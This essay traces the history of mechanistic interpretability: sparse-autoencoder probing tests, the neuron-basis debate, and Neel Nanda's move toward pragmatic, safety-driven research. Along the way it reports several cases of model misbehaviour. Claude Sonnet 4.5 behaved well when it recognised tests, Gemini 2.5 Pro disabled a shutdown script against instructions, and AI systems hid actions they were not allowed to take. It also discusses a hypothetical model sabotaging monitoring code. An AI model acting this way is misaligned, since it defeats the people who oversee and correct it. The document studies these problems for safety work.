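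Adam Gleave pointed out that even the circuits researchers understood best, such as the one that completes "John gave the bag to" with "Mary", looked very messy. He asked whether people would be able to reason about a frontier model even with a full explanation of it. Nanda said neither outcome would massively surprise him. He expected some broad patterns that people could follow, plus a huge number of rules of thumb. Anyone trying to explain 99.9% of a model's performance would have to account for all of those rules, but someone who only wanted to know whether the model had goals might not. Seeing a latent for "I'm deceiving my operator" activate might be enough, though he didn't expect it to be quite that clean.

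This works for many purposes, such as finding the main reason for a strange answer. It is less reassuring for an audit, because deception could be in the part that nobody has explained. When asked about this, Nanda said his intuition was that the more important something is to a model, the more dedicated circuitry it gets, and that few things matter more to a model with goals than pursuing them. He said nobody had tested this intuition, and he didn't know whether any current system had goals.

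The intuition is plausible for goals that a model pursues all the time. It is weaker for deception that is rarely useful, because training then puts little pressure on the model to develop much circuitry for it. Even if a concept is prominent inside a model, an SAE may not include it among its features, as DeepMind's own test soon suggested.

### The tests of 2024 and 2025

The abstract for Nanda's December 2024 NeurIPS talk lists the biggest problems with SAEs and the next steps as topics, but gives no verdict. His team published one in March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues noted that nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE against. They reasoned that SAEs should already make some useful task easier if they were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting deception.

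The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to detect one concept. They compared probes that used all the activations with probes restricted to a few SAE latents. They expected the restricted probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs has less opportunity to learn coincidental patterns in the training data.

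The 4,046 training prompts included jailbreaks, text added to get a model to comply with harmful requests. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks. Some of these prompts only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

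- The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.
- The best single latent did much worse and could not even fit the training prompts.
- Probes with somewhere between 5 and 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.
- Further training of the SAEs on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

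The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. A latent for question marks separated the harmful and harmless prompts suspiciously well, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data before running the comparison. The fix also helped the ordinary probe, so the results slightly understate the value of SAEs.

One task might just suit SAEs badly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 113 classification datasets. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, with Nanda as its main senior author. The team imagined a researcher who always picks whichever of five standard methods does best on validation data, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the choices improved test scores.

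With plenty of balanced data, the researcher would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would fall slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested conditions where they thought SAEs should have an advantage. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions. SAE probes also often did worse than an ordinary probe on eight datasets where the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

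One of those eight shows what can go wrong. A latent that seemed to represent mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French. It did not fire on the French phrase at all, so it represented something narrower than its label suggested.

The paper also shows how a weak comparison can make SAEs look good. SAE probes that used only the last token of a text beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, but the standard methods were still using only the last token. Once the researchers gave the standard methods a good way to use the whole text too, the figure fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the lead researchers say that this happened repeatedly, and that it was discouraging because they had wanted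 SAEs to win.

Both groups admitted that detecting chosen concepts is an imperfect test. Marks went further, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not help a probe handle unfamiliar data. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few concepts, which isn't really a question about SAEs. He also thought that using a probe purely as a classifier isn't interpretability, so if probes performed better, that would count against the need for interpretability in general.

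Marks seems right that the comparison can't settle whether SAEs find real features, and Smith and colleagues had become less sure that an ideal SAE should do better. But another of their results doesn't depend on this argument. An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the reconstruction was missing some of the relevant information.

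Nanda replied that more than one experiment had changed his mind. Several other attempts to use SAEs had failed, including attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from models. SAEs also had many technical faults, such as latents that didn't fire when they should have and missing features. The few successes seemed niche or contrived, and he thought good uses would have been easier to find if SAEs were as powerful as people had hoped.

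Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, which were unlikely to transform it soon. But they still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour and finding faults in datasets, and thought some work on their limitations was worthwhile.

### The challenge to superposition in 2026

These tests did not check whether neurons were as tangled as researchers thought, though that belief was the original reason for SAEs. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, addressed this question in October 2026 in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition to much of the field. In the image classifier InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata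 now says they misinterpreted the circuit, because no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

His main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. He could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer. He says that with a better architecture, but the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If so, a shortage of neurons can't have been the main reason the original's were so hard to interpret.

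He thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role expands from one pattern to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative signs of its activation. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main job. He acknowledges that this estimate is preliminary and depends on what counts as one job. The "do it yourself" neuron, for example, could count as having one job or several.

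In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published more systematic evidence from the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. The Goodfire team did three things:

1. They set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks to zero each time the model ran. Its loss rose by only 2.9%.
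2. They traced what makes each neuron fire and what its output affects, and grouped these patterns into roles. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others.
3. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using the description alone, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulated activations undid 73% of the repairable damage from deleting a neuron.

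Reaching 95% is less demanding than it sounds, because random text is usually easy to rule out. The 73% figure is more impressive, but it applies only where a neuron fires strongly. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reached a similar view by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

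Other researchers questioned how far these results extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether the methods work on those labs' unpublished architectures. The post also recalls that the field set out to explain unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may miss what the neuron does in those situations.

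inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the deletion test on 23 open models and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Each neuron may be easy to describe, but a person still can't follow hundreds of thousands of them for every word.

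Superposition may also remain in the residual stream, the running set of values that each layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it there but not in the neurons. The SAEs in DeepMind's harmful-intent test worked on the residual stream. If Linsefors is right, the original reason for building SAEs would remain even if neurons are clean.

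*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested individual neurons at detecting harmful text, a practical test much like the one that SAEs failed. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They did about as well as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had undergone further training. Neurons also require no second network, unlike an SAE.

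## Late 2025 and after: from full understanding to measurable tasks

Nanda's doubts soon went beyond SAEs. In July 2025 he gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on high-impact careers. He said he had once seen a low chance that mechanistic interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". A likely medium benefit can be worth as much as an unlikely huge one, so this isn't necessarily a lower estimate of the field's value. But he had given up the goal of understanding nearly everything that matters inside a model. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, wrote that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

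This limits what the audits Nanda imagined in 2023 could achieve. He no longer expected interpretability to rule out deception, and he didn't expect any other method to either. He compared ruling it out to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. He had already doubted such guarantees in Vienna, when his team still had high hopes for SAEs.

He set out an alternative in December 2025, at the Alignment Workshop in San Diego, in a talk summarising two posts he had just published. The main one is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he wrote with seven colleagues. "Pragmatic interpretability" is their name for research that starts from a safety problem and judges methods by measurable results on it. Two MATS talks, *The Story of Mech Interp* and *What Matters Right Now In Mechanistic Interpretability?*, were posted the month before, but the San Diego transcript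 is the best record of his new position.

### The test that Claude recognised

Nanda began with a problem that Anthropic had met while auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. Unfortunately, the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour:

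1. They took the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, along the lines of "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user".
2. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first. Whatever the two prompts have in common should largely cancel out, leaving mostly the difference between a test and real use.
3. They subtracted this difference from the model's activations while it took the alignment tests again.

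According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8% on tests that Nanda and his co-authors consider highly contrived, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. They also describe the fix as partial.

The meaning of the 8% is less clear. The hopeful reading is that it shows how the model acts when it thinks the situation is real. But the vector might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could cause the bad behaviour directly. The post says this possibility is important to check but probably isn't what happened here. The question is more pressing because several other steering vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test, yet did not lead it to blackmail anyone. Perhaps those vectors left some unspoken awareness in place, or perhaps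 the vector that produced the 8% did more than remove awareness. In either case, Anthropic had good reason not to take the 0% at face value.

Nanda drew two lessons from this. The first was that researchers could do the work only because models had recently become capable enough to show the problem. The second was that a simple vector, computed by subtraction, worked, while the field's years of ambitious reverse engineering had been "basically fucking useless" for it. SAEs did not beat the vector either, although his team would have predicted in 2024 that they would help with an abstract concept like this one.

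The case is weaker support for the research process that Nanda went on to recommend. Lindsey's team started by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, rather than by choosing a measurable task. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and that he is wary of focusing on them too much. Nanda and his co-authors accept that this works for Lindsey's team of five, which has excellent judgement and early access to new models, but they doubt that many of their readers are in the same position.

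### What a year of sparse autoencoders taught the team

The second case study is the DeepMind team's own work on SAEs. For the first half of 2024, the team mostly tried to reduce the SAEs' reconstruction error. Nanda doesn't think he learned much from this. The error fell, but nobody knew how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful.

The team learned more once it asked what people could do with SAEs. Nanda concluded that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations researchers would not have thought of. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, linear probes and steering vectors work better than SAEs.

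The probing experiments of early 2025 support the second half of that conclusion fairly well. The first half depends mostly on a few discoveries. In one project the team supervised, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study hallucinations when they came across latents that seemed to track whether the model had any information about a person or thing. Steering with these latents let them make the model decline to answer easy questions, or invent facts where it would normally answer "I don't know".

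In another study, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a team with an SAE won so easily that its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that the teams had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. These examples show that SAEs can turn up surprising things, but not how often other methods would have missed them.

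### From a long-term goal to an objective check

Nanda wants research to produce insights that are both true and useful for making AGI go well. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do intellectually. Since it did not exist yet, researchers could not test their methods on it directly. His process is meant to give them feedback anyway:

1. **Choose a long-term goal.** Start with a theory of change and pick a stepping stone towards it, which Nanda calls a North Star. One example is making future models believe that they are not being tested.
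2. **Choose a proxy task.** This is something measurable on today's models that tracks the goal. For the example, researchers could take a current model that behaves differently when it recognises a test and try to stop it from doing so.
3. **Explore for a limited time.** Nanda's team aims for two weeks, which he calls aggressive. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first, including changing the prompt or just reading what the model writes as it reasons.
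4. **Check the result objectively.** If the work hasn't produced something that helps on an objective task, try another approach or another problem.

When curiosity drives a project, the proxy task can come last. Nanda's team wants such projects to start somewhere likely to be fruitful. It cites Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, who studied how training turns an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. They compared the two models' predictions token by token and found that most of the large differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. When they supplied the "Wait", the ordinary model was decent at reconsidering too. This suggested that it already had the skill but didn't use it at the right times.

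Venhoff and Arcuschin then tested the idea by building a hybrid in which the ordinary model generated the text and the reasoning model only determined when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This is a much better test than checking whether a story about activations is plausible, because the hybrid could easily have failed.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that detects only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss a model that deceives people strategically. Nanda and his co-authors therefore want researchers to keep asking how the task might differ from the real goal, and to replace it if it stops tracking that goal. This helps, but someone still has to judge whether success on a current model is evidence about a much more capable one, since a score on the proxy task can't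 settle that.

### Which problems to choose

In San Diego, Nanda described three filters for choosing a problem:

- It should be on the critical path to AGI going well.
- Interpretability researchers should have an advantage over other researchers in working on it.
- People should be able to study it empirically on today's models.

The second filter is broad. Interpretability researchers know how to work with a model's internals, whether the goal is to understand the model or only to control it. They also have experience investigating strange behaviour carefully, which can be useful even without looking at activations. Nanda therefore included a lot of work that few people would have called mechanistic interpretability in 2023.

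Nanda's example was a model that puts a serious security vulnerability into important monitoring code. It might be trying to escape oversight, or it might just be confused. He thought the people in charge would not respond properly unless somebody could rigorously explain what happened, why, and whether they should worry.

His team had already done a small investigation of this kind with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer when a message warned it that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the researchers had explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. To investigate this apparent self-preservation, the researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested a conflict between finishing the maths and allowing the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown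 took absolute priority, the model always complied.

The researchers stopped there, without examining the model's internals. Their explanation is convincing for Gemini because it predicted which change would fix the behaviour, but it may not apply to other models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

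### How this fits with the 2023 advice

At EA Global, Nanda had said that effective altruists often cared too much about theories of change. Two and a half years later, he was telling researchers to start with one. His view seems to have changed gradually. In July 2025 he was still telling 80,000 Hours that it is hard to predict how research will lead to good outcomes, and that he was most convinced by the simple argument that people are probably safer if they understand something that could be dangerous.

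The two positions are partly compatible. Nanda's 2023 advice assumed that every theory of change depended on better basic science. By late 2025 he could point to cases like Sonnet 4.5, where a very incomplete understanding was enough. If researchers can work on some safety problems without waiting for better basic science, their choice of problem matters much more. He still valued curiosity, as long as researchers regularly checked where it was leading.

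Nanda's advice to people choosing a first project changed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with at least a tentative proxy task, especially to people early in their careers, because exploring without one takes more judgement. The post also says that toy models and very small language models, such as GPT-2 Small, are too different from frontier models to be good places to explore freely. Projects on them now need an unusually convincing goal and proxy task. That would apply to much of what Nanda presented at EA Global, including modular addition and the circuit that completes "John gave the bag to".

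### Objections and replies

The longest discussion under the post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, began with a commenter whom others call Richard. He is almost certainly Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, since he mentions his own research on "coalitional agency", which Ngo has written about. He was sceptical of reasoning about theories of change, comparative advantage and work that produces results within ten years, because he expected it to steer people away from important science. He wrote that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for the greatest breakthroughs in advance, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them.

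Newton and Darwin are evidence that curiosity can lead to major discoveries, but not of how often it does, since people forget the investigations that led nowhere. Nanda's process also requires less foresight than the objection implies, because researchers only have to start somewhere promising and find a way to check what they learn, not predict what a discovery will do for the world. The work on modular addition would pass the check, because deleting the key frequencies had the effect expected from the algorithm. But it would be hard to justify as a promising place to start, so a researcher who followed the 2025 advice might never have begun it. Ngo therefore seems right that the process would filter out some good basic science.

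Nanda and his co-authors anticipated a version of this objection in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They say that undirected research might produce the most important insights, that their own team disagrees about how much of it to do, and that some of the field should keep doing it. Their claim is about what the next researcher should work on. They think basic science already attracts more people than its value justifies, because many researchers enjoy it most. This is plausible, but they admit it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering in particular is overcrowded.

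Someone, apparently Nanda's DeepMind colleague Rohin Shah, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work. Ngo then clarified that such work might well reduce the risk from AI, but only if people got lucky. He called pragmatic interpretability significantly more principled than other work he was criticising, but worried that it would drift from fixing models towards collecting evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. They disagree about whether incremental safety research can be relied on to help, and the exchange doesn't resolve this.

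Other commenters raised different issues:

- One, apparently Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for changing course openly when most people do so quietly. But he called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed a culture of genius worship.
- Another questioned whether today's ordinary models are good stand-ins for future ones. Researchers can sometimes extract a secret by writing the start of a model's answer for it, such as "My secret plan is", but a more capable model might notice the trick. The commenter preferred to train models to have the relevant property, such as awareness of this trick, and test methods on those. One of the post's authors agreed that this works for testing something specific, but doubted that free exploration of such artificial models would reveal much about real ones.
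- A third asked whether Anthropic could make Sonnet 4.5 think that it was always in a test, since it behaved so well in tests. There seems to have been no reply. It might reduce the kinds of misbehaviour that the tests cover, but it would also make the model's good behaviour depend on a false belief.

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, responded in a talk at a NeurIPS workshop a few days later. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares pragmatic interpretability to the work of the glassmakers of Murano, who ground lenses for spectacles and improved many people's lives. Galileo used the same glass to look at the sky for no practical reason and found moons around Jupiter. AI is the first intelligence other than our own that people can take apart, so Bau wants researchers to use it to ask what thinking is.

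A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had long worked on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and edited the essay. This brings him closer to Nanda, who also wants curiosity to have some direction. They still differ about the goal, since Bau would pursue questions about belief and meaning even if the answers had no practical use.

### The case for staying ambitious

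Other critics argued that pragmatic work can't achieve enough. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that ambitious interpretability could transform the whole alignment problem, for example by guaranteeing that an AI honestly reports its beliefs, while pragmatic interpretability might only make existing safety strategies work somewhat better. This fairly describes what Nanda was offering. His answer, in effect, is that no method can provide that guarantee, so giving it up loses nothing, but if he is wrong, the loss could be very large.

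*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the subtler criticism that looking inside a model takes extra effort, yet the results must compete with methods that take less effort and use only the model's outputs. Over time, only the research that beats those methods will survive, even if other research taught people more. This is a real risk for work on new methods, but less of a problem for projects that try to explain something, because Nanda and his co-authors would accept a surprising prediction that turns out to be correct without requiring it to beat every alternative.

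*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 response to Nanda's post and to Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that each gets something important right but also misses something. It credits the pragmatic side with seeing that progress has to be grounded in actual behaviour and data.

A technique that Anthropic published in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al.), shows how the two approaches can overlap. Two copies of a language model are trained together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers used the descriptions to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents with this tool also did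 better than the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

This is far more complicated than subtracting the activations on two prompts, but it passes the kind of test that Nanda proposed. It also helps researchers notice unspoken awareness in the first place, a problem that steering does not solve. The descriptions need checking because training rewards those that help rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their main examples with other methods.

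### The field in 2026

By 2026 the disagreement was prominent enough to shape a workshop at ICML. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno write in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that they designed the programme to encourage debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches. It was the third workshop in a series, and the second had attracted more than 600 people. The abstract does not name Nanda, but he may still have helped organise the workshop, since abstracts often leave out some organisers. Arcuschin Moreno appears to be the Ivan Arcuschin whose work on reasoning models Nanda's team supervised.

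Anthropic's interpretability team then described a similar change in its own work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding how models work by breaking them into interpretable components, but had moved substantially over the previous year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic science, including research on how training generalises.

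Lindsey explains the change by pointing to what models now do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things. Nanda's security vulnerability example from a year earlier was very similar, but hypothetical.

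Nanda did not necessarily persuade Anthropic. His main example in San Diego was work by Lindsey's own team, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists Lindsey among the people who had already made these points. Anthropic may have influenced Nanda more than he influenced it, or both groups may have reacted to the same changes in AI.

Lindsey's first reason also counts against part of Nanda's advice. The shutdown investigation was quick because Gemini wrote down why it was resisting. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, reading what they wrote will work less often, and researchers will more often have to study their internals.
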